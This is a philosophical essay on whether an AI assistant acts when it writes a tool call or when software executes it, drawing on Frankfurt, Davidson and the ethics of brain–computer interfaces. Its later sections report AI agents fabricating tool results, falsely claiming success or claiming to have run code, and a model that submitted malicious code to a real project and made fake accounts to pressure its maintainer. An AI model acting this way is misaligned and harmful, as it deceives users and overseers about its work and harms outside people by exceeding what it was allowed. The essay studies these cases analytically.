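Discretion concerns whether someone else intervenes, whereas Harry Frankfurt's work on action is about whether the agent stays in control. Frankfurt rejected the causal theory in 1978, arguing that a person acts when a movement is under the person's guidance as it occurs, whatever its causes.

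Di Nucci (2013), in *Action, Deviance, and Guidance*, defends this idea and explains that guidance doesn't require constant intervention. In Frankfurt's example, a driver coasting downhill is satisfied with the car's speed and direction, so he never touches the controls. He still guides the car, because he is "prepared to intervene if necessary" and could do so more or less effectively.

Di Nucci supports the condition with cases in which the right causes are present but control is missing. Davidson imagined a climber who wants to be rid of the man hanging from his rope and knows that loosening his grip would do it. The thought unnerves him so much that his grip loosens. His desire and belief caused the movement, but he didn't let go intentionally. Something similar could happen if an assistant drafts a call in its reasoning while considering whether to cancel the meeting, and a faulty parser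 runs the draft. The model's deliberation would have caused the cancellation, but the model wouldn't have cancelled the meeting in the ordinary sense.

Frankfurt's condition counts against the view that execution is the model's own movement. The driver of the coasting car could have braked, but the network isn't processing the conversation while cancel_event runs. If the function starts deleting the whole weekly series instead of the 3 pm meeting, the model can't stop it, and can detect the error only if the result shows it.

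The harness may be able to intervene where the model can't, for instance by stopping a function that takes too long or retrying one that fails. But Frankfurt also distinguished movements that an agent guides from movements guided by a mechanism that isn't the agent. A person's pupils, for example, widen in dim light and narrow in bright light, which serves a purpose but isn't an action the person performs. Whether the harness's corrections count as guidance by the agent depends on whether the harness is part of the agent, so it would be circular to use Frankfurt's guidance condition to decide whether it is.

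Writing the call is a better candidate for where the act occurs, because the network can adjust the rest of the call with each new token, though it usually can't delete a token it has already written.

The assistant can still have cancelled the meeting, just as an archer can hit a target with an arrow they can't guide after releasing it. The guidance condition counts against treating the code as a limb, but not against treating it as an instrument, though the code is more like an arrow than a hammer.

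An assistant can keep more control if it works through the screen. Anthropic's tools for operating a desktop or a browser run through the same loop as other tools that the developer's application executes. To cancel the meeting this way, the model might look at a screenshot of the calendar, click on the 3 pm slot, and look at a new screenshot. If it has opened the wrong meeting, it can close that one and try again. If a dialog appears with options to delete one event or the whole series, the model can read them before choosing.

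Here the model guides the cancellation as a whole, even though it is idle while each click runs. It can check the result and correct errors only between clicks, and whether that is enough depends on what can go wrong during each one. Most clicks in a calendar are easy to undo. The last click, on "Delete", may be hard to undo, and that step is the whole operation when the model calls cancel_event instead.

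The number of calls matters less than whether the model receives useful information between them. A harness could let the model start a long-running command, receive regular reports, and stop the command with a second tool. The model would then satisfy Frankfurt's condition for much of the execution, even though it started the command with a single call.

### One program that makes many calls

A model can also arrange for many tool calls to be executed without seeing any of the executions. OpenAI's *Programmatic Tool Calling* describes a feature that lets a model write a JavaScript program that calls tools. OpenAI runs the program in an isolated environment without direct network access, so the program can affect outside systems only through the tools the developer has enabled.

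In OpenAI's example, a program simultaneously looks up a product's stock and demand, finds 42 units available and 31 requested, and returns a shortage of zero. The developer's application runs the two lookups, while OpenAI runs the program that combines them. The log contains one item for the program and one for each call it makes, and a "caller" field links those calls to the program.

Suppose a user asks the assistant to cancel all of today's meetings that have fewer than two participants. The model could write this:

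```javascript
const events = await tools.list_events({ day: "today" });
for (const e of events) {
  if (e.participants < 2) {
    await tools.cancel_event({ event_id: e.id });
  }
}
```

If four meetings fit the model's rule, the program makes five calls, one to list the events and four to cancel those meetings. The model chose the rule, but the program identified the meetings it covered, so the model may never have written the identifier evt_1500 or had it in its prompt.

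Counting acts by emission gives one act here, writing the program, while counting by execution gives the lookup and four cancellations. Davidson's approach also gives one act, which can be described by each of its four results. Goldman's theory treats each meeting's cancellation as a separate act because each exemplifies a different property.

The model could also write four direct calls to cancel the same meetings. It could write them one at a time, reading each result before writing the next, or write all four in a single response, as OpenAI's models can, and get the results together. Only the first method gives the model a chance to change course after each cancellation.

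OpenAI's advice on when to use programs closely resembles Frankfurt's condition, although its reasons are practical. OpenAI recommends a program when the sequence of steps is predictable, and direct calls when each result "requires fresh model judgment". It also recommends direct calls by default for anything that writes data or needs approval, so it would not encourage the program above.

The program is an instrument that the model made for the occasion, not a second party that the model asked to cancel the meetings, as the "caller" field might suggest. The program can't decline, and its *if* statement carries out a choice the model made when writing it. A tenant who signs one standing order at a bank may truthfully say that they paid the rent twelve times last year. Similarly, "four cancellations" and "one act" can both be true if the first counts what the assistant brought about and the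 second counts what it did to bring it about.

If a program on OpenAI's system calls a remote tool that needs approval, it pauses until someone answers. If cancel_event were such a tool, that person would receive four permission requests from a single program, and the model would not be running when they arrived. If the person refused the third, the code the model had already written would determine whether the fourth was sent.

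## Acting through a decoder: the comparison with brain–computer interfaces

Some people with paralysis use a brain–computer interface (BCI), which records their brain activity and uses software to turn it into commands for a device such as a cursor, a wheelchair or a robotic arm. Philosophers disagree about whether the person acts when the device moves, and about which part of the sequence is the act. Their debate closely resembles the one about tool calls, except that nobody doubts that a person has intentions.

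### From brain signal to moving device

*Doing Things with Thoughts* (Steinert, Bublitz and colleagues, 2018) describes how brain–computer interfaces work. Electrodes on the scalp, on the surface of the brain or inside its tissue pick up electrical activity. Software amplifies and digitises the signal, extracts the useful features and translates them into a command. The translating software, called the decoder, sometimes picks the wrong command or misses one.

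In an active BCI, the user performs a mental task, often imagining a movement. Imagining a right-hand movement produces a different pattern of brain activity from imagining a left-hand one, so each can stand for a different command. In a reactive BCI, letters flash on a screen one after another, and the brain responds in a characteristic way about 300 milliseconds after a flash of the letter the user is attending to. A passive BCI only monitors states such as workload or boredom, and the user doesn't have to do anything.

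The commands can also vary in detail. With goal selection, the user tells a wheelchair to drive to the bathroom and the machine works out the route. With process control, the user steers, for example by repeating "right, right, right". Calling cancel_event is like goal selection, while clicking through the calendar on a screen is closer to process control.

### Which of these events are actions?

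Steinert and colleagues apply the causal theory of action. Suppose someone wants to select a red circle on a screen and imagines moving a thumb to do so. The person's intention causes the selection and makes sense of it, so the selection is an action. If a passive BCI makes a game easier because the player is frustrated, no intention of the player's caused the change, so it isn't the player's action.

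They also require some control over the event. Executory control is giving the command that starts it, guidance control is being able to alter it while it is happening, and veto control is being able to stop it. Steinert and colleagues suggest that an action needs executory or guidance control, and that a veto alone is not enough. Some engineers are working on devices that predict what a user wants and start without a command. These might be the easiest to use, but they would give the user less of the control that action seems to require.

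A model that writes a tool call has something like executory control. But the program described earlier, which read a probe inside the network and then wrote the opening of the model's response, resembles a passive BCI more than a parser does, because it classifies an internal state that the model never put into words. By the standard of Steinert and colleagues, skipping a tool because of that program would probably not be the model's own act.

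BCIs also raise a legal problem, because the US Model Penal Code defines an act as a bodily movement. A person who deliberately used a BCI to injure someone with a distant machine would therefore not have acted in the legal sense. Steinert and colleagues propose that acts should include "mental acts that produce an effect in the external world". They acknowledge that BCI users would then lose some of the protection the law has so far given to freedom of thought. They are wary of the broader phrase "willed physical movements", because the head of a multinational company asleep in New York could then be said to act through machines in factories around the world. A similar concern applies to counting a distant server's operation as an assistant's own movement.

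Buller (2020), in *Brain-Computer Interfaces and the Translation of Thought into Action*, argues that using present devices doesn't meet the conditions for intentional physical action, because the user's intention is not the proximate cause of the movement and the movement doesn't depend on the intention reliably or closely enough. Some philosophers would reply that the user at least tries to move, and that trying is what matters. Buller doubts that imagining a movement counts as trying to make it when the device is unfamiliar and gives little sensory feedback.

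The point about proximate causes may show only that moving a device through a BCI isn't a basic action, because the user does it by doing something else. It could still be intentional. Someone who switches on a kettle to boil water boils it intentionally, even though the proximate cause of the boiling is a heating element.

In a later chapter of *Clinical Neurotechnology meets Artificial Intelligence*, edited by Friedrich, Wolkenstein and colleagues (2021), Buller is more open to counting BCI use as action. He describes LC, who has a spinal injury and moves a robotic limb by concentrating on directional symbols on a screen. The brain activity that drives the limb differs from the activity behind an intention to move an arm. But LC may come to identify with the limb's movements, and Buller concludes that using a BCI can be intentional action without resembling ordinary movement.

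Rainey, Maslen and Savulescu (2020) argue in *When Thinking is Doing* that law and ethics should generally treat action through a BCI as ordinary action. In their main example, Bob controls a robotic arm by vividly imagining its movements. During an argument the arm punches Alex, and Bob says he didn't mean it. Few people would believe him if he had used his own arm, but with the robotic arm he may have imagined the punch involuntarily, or the decoder may have mistaken one signal for another.

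Rainey and colleagues also ask whether the act is complete once the user triggers the device or includes what the device then does. The same question arises about emitting and executing a tool call. They observe that a person catching a ball normally concentrates on the ball, while a BCI user concentrates on controlling the device. BCI use is therefore more like catching with a net, and they suggest treating it as complicated tool use. The chapter *Culpability, Control, and Brain-Computer Interfaces* also favours the tool model, at least for judging blame. It holds that we need not know whether the device decoded the user's intention correctly before deciding whether the user is culpable.

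### Does practice remove the extra step?

Steinert and colleagues say that moving a device through an active or reactive BCI is never a basic action, because the user does it by first performing a mental act. Drosselmeier and Sellmaier (2021), in *Skilled Action and the Ethics of Brain-Computer Interfaces*, reply that this describes beginners, and that skilled users operate the device without a separate mental act, so moving it becomes a basic action. Practice seems to have a similar effect on a model that has used a tool's schema thousands of times in training.

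The evidence comes mostly from users' reports. Yashin (2025), in *Causal Deviance in Brain–Computer Interfaces (BCIs)*, cites a woman with 96 electrodes in her motor cortex who said she could control a robotic arm "automatically". Noland Arbaugh, the first person to receive a Neuralink implant, said he simply thought "about where I want the cursor to go". But Mehta (2025), in *Brain-Computer Interface tool use and the Contemplation Conundrum*, treats Arbaugh's control as non-basic and quotes his remark that "it just became intuitive for me to imagine the cursor moving". Both of Arbaugh's remarks are consistent with either basic or non-basic control, since a mental act can become so easy that the person stops noticing it. Yashin accepts that such reports have limited reliability.

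In *Brain-Computer Interfaces and the Philosophy of Mind and Action*, Drosselmeier (2025) uses BCIs to address questions about agency, mental causation and the relation between mind and brain. Drosselmeier argues that human thought and action are continuous with lower-level processes but cannot be reduced to them. If that is right, even a complete record of the signals entering a decoder would not replace a description of what the user did.

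Whether using a BCI can be a basic action also affects how to describe a malfunction. If the user's act is mental, it is over before the decoder goes wrong, but if the act is moving the device, a decoder fault can cast doubt on whether the user acted at all.

### The climber, the pigs and the lucky blink

The causal theory has to deal with cases in which the right mental states cause the right result in the wrong way, which philosophers call causal deviance. In the standard example, Davidson's climber loses his grip because the thought of letting go unnerves him. Defenders of the theory therefore say that an intention must cause an action "in the right way", and they disagree about what that means.

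Yashin contrasts the climber with another of Davidson's examples, in which a man shoots at someone and misses, but the shot startles a herd of wild pigs, which trample the victim to death. The gunman clearly acted when he fired, and the unusual events came afterwards, so this is consequential deviance. The climber's case is basic deviance, because the fault lies between the mental state and the movement, so it is doubtful whether he acted at all.

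To see how basic deviance could arise in a machine, Yashin imagines a user who looks at an image on a screen and selects it with a BCI. The device is good enough, and the user practised enough, for the selection to be a basic action. Yashin then describes three ways in which the selection might succeed:

- The user blinks by accident. The blink disturbs the recording, and only because of that disturbance does the decoder detect the intention.
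- The decoder makes an error that should have stopped the selection, but a second computing error cancels out the first.
- The interface itself works perfectly, but its designer has added a module that sometimes swaps "select" for "delete". This time the module tries to swap the commands and fails.

In Yashin's view, the first two cases are deviant and the third is not. In the third, a working interface carried out the user's command, and only an interference with it failed. The user couldn't tell the three cases apart, and the devices are about equally effective overall. The second case differs from the third because its fault lies inside the system through which the user acts, rather than outside it. For ordinary movements, the body is the boundary of that system, but for a BCI someone has to work out which parts of the machine belong to it.

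Several standard ways of ruling out deviance don't work for BCIs. One requires the intention to guide the movement throughout, and another requires that a small change in the intention would change the movement. A device with a few fixed commands can't meet either condition even when it works properly, so these accounts imply that paralysed people never act through such devices. Yashin prefers reliability accounts, which require that the route from intention to result regularly produces such results in similar circumstances. These accounts still need a way to draw the system's boundary, and Yashin doesn't offer a complete one.

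### A garbled call that comes out right

Yashin's cases concern people, but extending them to tool calls gives a success that separates the candidate views. Suppose the assistant's written reasoning correctly identifies the 3 pm meeting as evt_1500. When it calls cancel_event, it leaves out the last digit:

```json
{ "event_id": "evt_150" }
```

No event has that identifier. But the parser also has a fault, which adds the last character of the previous call's identifier to the new one. The previous call looked up evt_0930, so the parser adds a 0 and passes on "evt_1500". The function then removes the right meeting from the calendar.

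The model's choice was one of the causes, since without it the meeting would still be on the calendar. But if the previous call had looked up evt_1015, the parser would have produced evt_1505, which might have been another meeting or nothing at all. On a reliability account, the link between the choice and the cancellation is too accidental for the assistant to have cancelled the meeting in the ordinary way. A parser designed to correct mistyped identifiers would be more reliable, but the software would then contribute to the choice.

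The kind of deviance depends on where the act occurs. If the assistant acts by writing the call, it did act, though clumsily, and the luck came afterwards, as with the pigs. If the act is the execution, the luck came between the decision and the act, as with the climber, and it is doubtful whether the assistant acted at all.

The fault can also occur in different places. Suppose the model writes evt_1500 correctly, the software that turns tokens into text drops the last 0, and the faulty parser happens to restore it. This matches Yashin's case of two errors that cancel out. Suppose instead that all this software works, but an engineer has added a test program that swaps identifiers at random, and the program crashes before it can swap evt_1500. In that case, it would be natural to say that the assistant simply cancelled the meeting.

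Treating these two cases differently requires counting the parser as part of the system through which the assistant acts and the test program as outside interference. That distinction is reasonable, but on the execution view, whether the assistant acted at all depends on it. On the emission view, the assistant acted in both cases, and the distinction affects only whether "cancelled the meeting" fairly describes what it did.

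### Inferring a command and reading one

A BCI user and a model both have to learn an interface and rely on software that can misread them. When nothing happens, it may be unclear whether the user failed to give a command or the decoder missed it, just as engineers may be unable to tell a model's error from a parser's.

A tool call, unlike the signal a BCI records, is already symbolic. An imagined thumb movement has no connection to a red circle until someone sets up the device to link them, and the decoder has to infer the command from a noisy recording. The call names the operation and the event, so an engineer can compare the parser's output with the text the model wrote. When a BCI is used outside a laboratory task with a known target, the main check on the decoder is the user's own report of what they intended.

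Symbols also make it easier to separate considering an action from commanding it. Mehta imagines Arbaugh playing chess through his implant and considering two pawn moves, to d3 and d4. Imagining either move activates overlapping areas of the brain, so the decoder might play the one he was only considering. Mehta calls the result voluntary but unintentional, though "voluntary" describes the imagining better than the move. Mehta says researchers know of no neural marker that separates intending an action from only imagining it. *Two Problems of Moral Luck for Brain-Computer Interfaces* warns that a device may confuse the two because the difference in brain activity may be subtle.

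Tool-call formats include an explicit marker that separates calls from other text. A model can consider which of two meetings to cancel without cancelling either, as long as the software acts only on text after the marker. The marker shows that the text has the form of a command, which is more information than a BCI decoder gets, but it doesn't show that the model is committed to the result.

A person can also notice when a device makes a mistake. In the interview study *What is it like to use a BCI?*, users felt that they were the agent partly because the output matched what they had in mind. Someone who means to select an image and sees it disappear has a reason to say that the device got it wrong. A model can detect a mistake only from the text that comes back. In the garbled call, that text might be only a message that the cancellation succeeded, and the model would have no sign of the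 error unless it reread its own call.

People's sense of control is fallible, though. Steinert and colleagues describe an experiment in which participants rated their control over a virtual hand highly, although the BCI that supposedly moved it didn't work. Users may also have a motive to blame the device. A journal editorial, *Understanding Technology, Changing the World* (2021), reports that BCI users apparently tend to deny responsibility for failed or harmful actions, while a German survey found strong support for holding users responsible.

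Many BCI users can also speak or move some part of their body, so they can correct the device or tell someone what they meant. Some patients who are almost completely paralysed can communicate only through the BCI. A model may likewise be able to act only through its text output, and even a complaint about the parser would have to go through software that handles that text.

Rainey and colleagues would judge an accident more leniently if the user needs a BCI wheelchair than if they drive one for fun. A model with no other way to act resembles the user who needs the wheelchair, but the reason for leniency is fairness to people with disabilities, and that reason doesn't apply to software.

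Having only one output also makes it harder to distinguish what a model meant from what it wrote. In the garbled call, the evidence that evt_150 was a slip is that the model had named evt_1500 in its earlier reasoning. Without that reasoning, we could tell from the log which meeting the user wanted to cancel, but not whether the model had identified the same one.

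## Failed and malformed calls: what it is for an agent to have tried

When a tool call fails, engineers and users often say that the model tried to call the tool. This doesn't imply that the call had its intended effect, such as removing a meeting from a calendar, but it does imply that the model did more than decide to make the call. Some calls break off so early that it is doubtful whether the model even tried. Philosophers have studied trying mostly through cases of people whose bodies don't do what they intend, so applying their conclusions to tool calls is again an extrapolation.

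### A hand that stayed still

In *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), William James quotes doctors' reports on patients who had lost all feeling in their limbs. One was a boy who could sense things only through his right eye and left ear. When someone held his fingers still, he thought he was opening and shutting his hand. Another doctor stopped a patient partway through an intended movement, and the patient thought his limb had reached the position he wanted.

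Ruben, in *The Physical Action Theory of Trying*, argues that such a patient must have tried to move. In his version of the case, the blindfold comes off and the patient is surprised to find that his hand hasn't moved. An intention alone wouldn't explain the surprise, since people often intend to do something at once but don't, through inertia or weakness of will. Philosophers call this "naked trying", because the patient tries without acting. Hornsby accepted in 1980 that it can happen, and wrote that even if all actions are tryings, "not all tryings are actions".

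A sceptic could say that the patient only believes he tried. Ruben thinks that people can't be wrong about whether they tried, and that anyone who disagrees has to explain how an otherwise rational person could make that mistake.

Ruben finds a similar view of trying in Gideon Yaffe's book *Attempts*, where an agent tries only if the relevant intention moves or guides them. By that standard, an assistant that has only decided to cancel the 3 pm meeting has not yet tried to cancel it, because the decision has not yet led to anything.

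A ban on tool calls that software enforces during generation may be the closest thing in a language model to a held-down hand. Suppose the network gives the token that opens a call a probability of 0.99, but the sampling routine has removed that token from the options, so the model writes prose. One could say that the model tried to make a call and the software prevented it. But the comparison holds only for that token, because the network then reads the prose it has just produced and continues from there, while the patient goes on believing that his hand has moved.

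### Does every action include a trying?

Brian O'Shaughnessy and Jennifer Hornsby argued that people try whenever they act intentionally, even when the action is easy. This conflicts with ordinary speech, because we don't normally say that a healthy person tried to toast a bagel. Wittgenstein wrote that when he raised his arm he did not usually try to raise it, and Robert Audi connects trying with resistance.

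*Are you trying?*, an essay on the Brains blog, explains O'Shaughnessy's answer. "The president is sober this morning" sounds odd on a normal day, but it may well be true, and it would be the right reply to someone who insisted that he was drunk at breakfast. Similarly, any action could fail in some unforeseen way, so we can always imagine a situation in which "he is trying to do it" would be the natural thing to say. O'Shaughnessy concludes that it is true even when it would be odd to say. The essay objects that the remark about the president is odd because it suggests that other mornings are different, whereas nobody would be shocked to hear that you usually toast a bagel without trying.

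Candlish and Wilson note how similar the two theories are. Both distinguish what makes a statement about trying true from what makes it appropriate to say, and both rely on the example of a patient who is surprised to find himself paralysed.

Hornsby cites with approval an example of Danto's that fits tool calls better than the bagel example. Danto dials Jones's number, gets no answer, and says he will try again, meaning that he will dial again. If he then reaches Jones, he has succeeded, although he did nothing differently. A call to cancel_event can likewise be identical, token for token, whether the calendar service is up or down. So if the model was trying to cancel the event when the service was down, it seems to have been trying when the service was up too.

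A follower of Wittgenstein can agree that the model did the same thing in a successful call and a failed one, and still say it "tried" only when the call failed. The disagreement over whether successful calls also involve trying makes little difference to failed calls, because both sides describe those as trying.

In his dissertation, *Acting, Willing and Trying* (1986), Timothy Cleveland objects that O'Shaughnessy and Hornsby can show that trying is an inner act only by presupposing it. Cleveland identifies trying with a movement that the agent performs. Ruben explains how such a view can handle failure. In his example, someone tries to stop a flood by lowering a barrier, but the barrier doesn't move. His trying can be his turning of the handle or, if the handle was stuck, the movement of his hand.

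Total paralysis is the hard case because the patient doesn't move at all. Cleveland, like George Wilson, replies that the patient performs some activity in his brain and intends that activity, whatever it is, to raise his arm. Ruben sees no reason to think the patient has an intention about something he can't identify. He also denies that the patient performs the brain activity, because the fact that something has to happen inside a person before they can act doesn't make it something they do.

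Cleveland's approach is easier to apply to tool calls, because a failed call nearly always leaves some text behind. That text can be the attempt, but whether it is one depends on what the model wrote it for, and the evidence for that varies greatly between kinds of failure.

### Before software accepts the call

Some failures contain no trace of a call. In NVIDIA's tests, GPT-OSS 120B answered a sum in prose when it was supposed to use a tool. If the model tried to do anything there, it tried to answer the sum. The probe studies found signals inside networks that a tool was needed, but registering a need isn't trying to meet it. The Llama models that announced a call and then didn't write one came slightly closer. But someone who says "I'll phone her" and never picks up the phone hasn't tried to phone her, and the models' announcements are likewise evidence of a decision at most.

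Other outputs stop just after the call begins. On the forum of Groq, a company that runs open models for developers, a user reported in the thread *Moonshotai/kimi-k2-instruct-0905 errors with tool calls* that responses kept breaking at the marker that opens the calls section. The user linked to a bug report about models that write this marker and then stop. Such a model has done more than decide, because it has started to write something. But the marker names no tool, and it would be odd to say that the model tried to call a tool but no particular one.

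The same thread contains a much more complete attempt that also failed. A developer's assistant was supposed to check whether an appointment was available. The model wrote the opening marker twice, then the Spanish word "función", then the name check_check_availability:0 and an equals sign. It then wrote tidy arguments for a consultation between "This Friday 8am" and "This Friday 11pm", followed by the closing markers. The Groq representative asked whether the system prompt was in Spanish, and it wasn't. The developer saw the model "essentially try to function call" without getting the format right.

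According to a reply in the thread, Groq later made its parser quicker to flag output in which a model "tried to call a tool and failed". The developer's program then receives an error and can retry the request.

It is fair to say that the model "tried" here. The tool was presumably called check_availability, the arguments make sense together, and the model both opened and closed the call. It resembles a person who misdials. But a parser can detect only signs of a call, so in Groq's sense a model has "tried" when its output looks enough like a call to be rejected as a failed one. A sufficiently aggressive parser would report the same failure for a bare opening marker, or for an example that the model was quoting for a programmer.

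Google's Gemini models stop with the reason MALFORMED_FUNCTION_CALL when something similar happens. In *MALFORMED_FUNCTION_CALL finish reason happens too frequently with vertex AI*, a thread on Google's developer forum, one developer found that the model often wrote Python where the interface required JSON, mostly when the arguments were long strings or lists of objects. Another blamed unescaped quotation marks and line breaks, and estimated that adding one sentence to the system prompt had cut the failure rate from about 15% to 2%. A line of Python that names the right function and passes it the right values is clearly an attempt at the call, because only the notation is wrong.

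Developers can't always read that line. The thread's first poster complained that Google, unlike other companies, doesn't return the faulty call, which an application could use to tell the model what to fix. The developer who found the Python code could retrieve it through Google's Go library, but the Python library returned nothing. Without the text, the log records a failed call but doesn't show what the model was trying to call.

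The thread's opening post also includes a case of a missing tool. The developer gave Gemini 2.5 Flash a single tool, named "think", but told it in the system prompt that it had get_weather and absolutely had to call it. When asked about the weather in Tokyo, the model produced a malformed call in six of seven runs on Vertex AI, Google's cloud platform, but in about one in ten through Google's other interface. No one in the thread explains the difference.

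The model probably wrote a call to get_weather. It can't have called that tool, since there wasn't one, but it could have tried to, just as a person can try to open a door painted on a wall. Ruben makes the same point with someone who tries to skin a cat by a hopeless method, wrongly believing that it works. The model's mistake was reasonable, given the system prompt. Kimi K2's mistake was less reasonable when it named tools that had been available earlier in a chat but weren't offered in the current request.

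When a call is missing a required argument, what the model tried to do depends on what it had already decided. Anthropic describes such a call as Claude's "attempted use of a tool" and says the model usually lacked the information to use the tool correctly. Suppose the assistant calls cancel_event and leaves out event_id. If its reasoning had already identified the 3 pm meeting as evt_1500, the omission is a slip, and the assistant tried to cancel that meeting. If two meetings matched the user's description and the assistant never chose between them, it tried at most to cancel a meeting, but no particular one.

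Gurram saw calls with wrong parameter names in a harness whose prompt gave the tools' names but not their parameters. Some came close, using "duration" where the calendar tool required "duration_minutes". Others used "param", a placeholder from the prompt's example. A model that writes "duration" seems to be specifying how long a meeting should last, whereas one that copies "param" may only be reproducing the form of a call.

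### After the call is valid

A person may refuse to approve a valid call to cancel a meeting. The model has then done everything it could, so it would be natural to say "it tried to cancel the meeting, but I stopped it." But if the model's prompt says that a person reviews each cancellation, the model is only asking for permission and hasn't yet tried to cancel the meeting, just as someone who asks for permission to leave a room hasn't yet tried to leave.

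Approval can also come after execution. In July 2026, during a test of hacking skills, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (UK AI Security Institute [AISI], 2026) describes this as an attempted attack that caused no real-world harm. Although the model had submitted the code and created the accounts, the attack was still only an attempt because it depended on the maintainer's approval.

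When the tool itself fails, the case is the same as Danto's unanswered phone. If the harness passes evt_1500 to cancel_event but the calendar service is down, the assistant's act fails to achieve its aim. Anthropic lets the developer mark such a result as an error, and this mark greatly affects what the model reports.

James's patients could control their limbs well as long as they could see them. The boy watched his arm through every movement, and when he couldn't see it, he lost track of what he had done. An agent relies on a tool's result in the same way. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* found that after a failure, agents asserted a value they didn't have, or invented a reason for withholding one, in 10–25% of cases, depending on the prompt. When the response stated that the tool had failed, agents reported the failure honestly. Adding one sentence that named a failure state cut dishonest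 reports by an order of magnitude.

*When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) traces the problem to the moment when the agent accepts faulty data, before any retry. So a false report of success after a silent failure is no reason to doubt that the agent tried, since the patient with the restrained hand would also have reported success.

A call can also succeed without the assistant finding out. The harness runs cancel_event and the meeting is deleted, but the connection drops before the result gets back. Davidson described a man who presses hard on his pen, hoping to make ten legible carbon copies, but doesn't know whether he is succeeding. Davidson held that if he is, he is making ten copies intentionally, even though he could be sure only that he was trying. By the same reasoning, the assistant has cancelled the meeting even though it never received the result.

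The man can lift the sheets and look, and an agent should likewise check what happened before it acts again. A second attempt to cancel evt_1500 would do no harm, because the meeting is already gone. But retrying a tool like place_order, from the simulated shop in Gurram's benchmark, could buy the goods twice. Engineers often prevent this by attaching an identifier to each request, so the receiving service can recognise a repeat. The harness can reuse the identifier if it resends the original call, but if the model writes a new call, Anthropic's format gives that call a new identifier, and the service may be unable to tell a retry from a second purchase.

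If we count acts by how many times the model writes the call, there is one act when the harness resends the call and two when the model writes it again, though the customer receives two parcels either way. The retries that Groq recommends don't risk a duplicate delivery, because a call that the parser rejected never ran.

An agent can also fail to check an available result. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes an agent booking flights through a website. It clicked on an element, waited without taking the snapshot that would have shown the page, and wrote "Perfect!", although the booking was incomplete. It then created two real events in Google Calendar, with flight times and the status "confirmed", and told the user that everything was booked. The agent had tried to book the flights and failed, but it had succeeded in adding them to the calendar.

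### Claims without calls

In 2025, the research organisation Transluce reported that a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 often claimed to have run Python code when it had no tool for running code. In one conversation, the model said it had used a laptop outside ChatGPT.

No trying is left in a case like this, and the reason bears on James's patient. Ruben's argument depends on trusting people's beliefs about whether they tried, because he sees no good explanation of how someone could be mistaken. A language model's mistake is easy to explain. Sentences like "I ran the code and got 17" are common in training text and follow naturally when a user asks for a calculation to be checked, so a model can produce one whether or not anything happened. Without a movement or a trustworthy report, there is no reason to credit the model with naked trying.

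More recent measurements group this kind of case with others. Gurram's scoring program labels a run "fabricated" if the agent asserts a result although no call ran, or claims a change that never succeeded. The second condition includes an agent that tried to delete something by calling delete_event, got an error and announced success. Most of the commercial models' runs without a tool result contained a written request, which the harness skipped because the model had added a final answer. It is doubtful whether those models were trying to find anything out, since they supplied the answer before a tool could respond.

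Such claims are easily mistaken for real actions. On the same 306 runs, Gemini-2.0-Flash, which rarely got a tool executed, scored 63.4% on a test that compared words in its answers with a reference text, but only 5.6% on Gurram's program, which checks the calls that ran. Human annotators did not do much better than the word test. Gurram examined 18 disagreements between the program and a majority of three annotators. In eight, the agent had executed no tool but described a plausible result. In four others, the agent had correctly declined to do something, such as cancel an event that didn't exist, and the annotators marked it wrong because their reference assumed that the action had taken place.

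A false claim can also be part of a genuine act. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* describes an agent that had to send a new employee a welcome email with the staff handbook attached. The email said the handbook was attached, but the call contained no attachment. The agent sent the email but did not try to attach the handbook, just as a person who forgets an attachment has not tried to attach it.

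### When the tool is simulated

When a tool is simulated, the model still decides on and writes the call, but the call has no real effect. AISI has tested Mythos 5 with both simulated and real tools. The July test had access to the live internet. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 122 runs across several models, and in 10 of them an agent took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) attributes nine of these to Mythos 5, out of its 43 runs.

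In follow-up experiments for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) gave models a summary of the work up to the attack and let them continue. The researchers never executed the models' tool calls. Instead, a simulator without internet access wrote realistic responses, so a model could submit malicious code and read that the submission had gone through, although no project had received it.

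Järviniemi and colleagues write that the models "attack" in these experiments. That is correct if the act occurs when a model emits the call, but not if it occurs when the call is executed. Whether the models tried to attack depends on what they took the situation to be. A pilot who knows she is in a flight simulator isn't trying to land an aircraft, but someone who fires a gun at a person, unaware that a friend has loaded it with blanks, is trying to shoot them.

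The evidence is mixed. The team edited the summary to suggest or state that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. With 16 such edits, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked separately, that an attack would harm a real person, but it went ahead in every sample. That looks like the case of the gun. In other samples, Mythos 5 dismissed the maintainer as simulated in its reasoning, sometimes only because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant. That looks more like the case of the flight simulator, though the pilot has better reason to believe the situation is simulated. The team left GPT-6 Astra out of this part of the study because it was too aware of the simulation for them to trust the results.

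In July, the mismatch was reversed. Mythos 5 called the people it was targeting "personas", but they were real, and the model created real accounts, whatever it was trying to do.

### Does a retry show an aim?

Persistence is one of the marks of an intention, and Claude appears to persist when it corrects and resends an invalid call. But a retry can come from several places, and in the next two cases the persistence is in a loop that the developer wrote. When a developer's program reacts to Groq's error by sending the same request again, the network starts afresh, with nothing in its prompt about the failure. One developer in the Gemini thread has a program that sends the faulty Python back with an instruction to fix it. If that doesn't work, the program changes a setting to force the model to make a call.

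A retry is informative about the model only if the model reads the error and writes a new call without being told to. Even then, the retry could be a habit from training, since a corrected call normally follows an error message. Being a habit wouldn't rule out an aim, since people also learn to rattle a door that sticks, and they do it because they want to get in.

We can tell whether an assistant aims to get the meeting cancelled or just has a habit of resending corrected calls by varying the error it receives. If the error is that someone has already cancelled evt_1500, an assistant with that aim should stop. If the error is that remove_event has replaced cancel_event, it should switch tools. An assistant with only the habit would call cancel_event again in both cases.

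Existing results suggest that many agents would do poorly. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* lists looping on a persistent fault and drifting from the original goal among the ways recovery goes wrong, and a steady aim should prevent both. Gurram tested something close to this by altering calls after the model had written them. If the model wrote a call for the weather in London, for instance, the harness sent one for Manchester. The model couldn't prevent the swap, but it could notice that the result was wrong and call again. Across 1,085 pairs of runs, the share of wrong final answers rose from 52.4% to 74.5%. Where the altered calls ran without errors, it rose by 44.7 percentage points. An agent that checked results against its aim should have caught more of these changes, although some, such as a date moved by 180 days, may have been hard to spot. Most of the models were also older.

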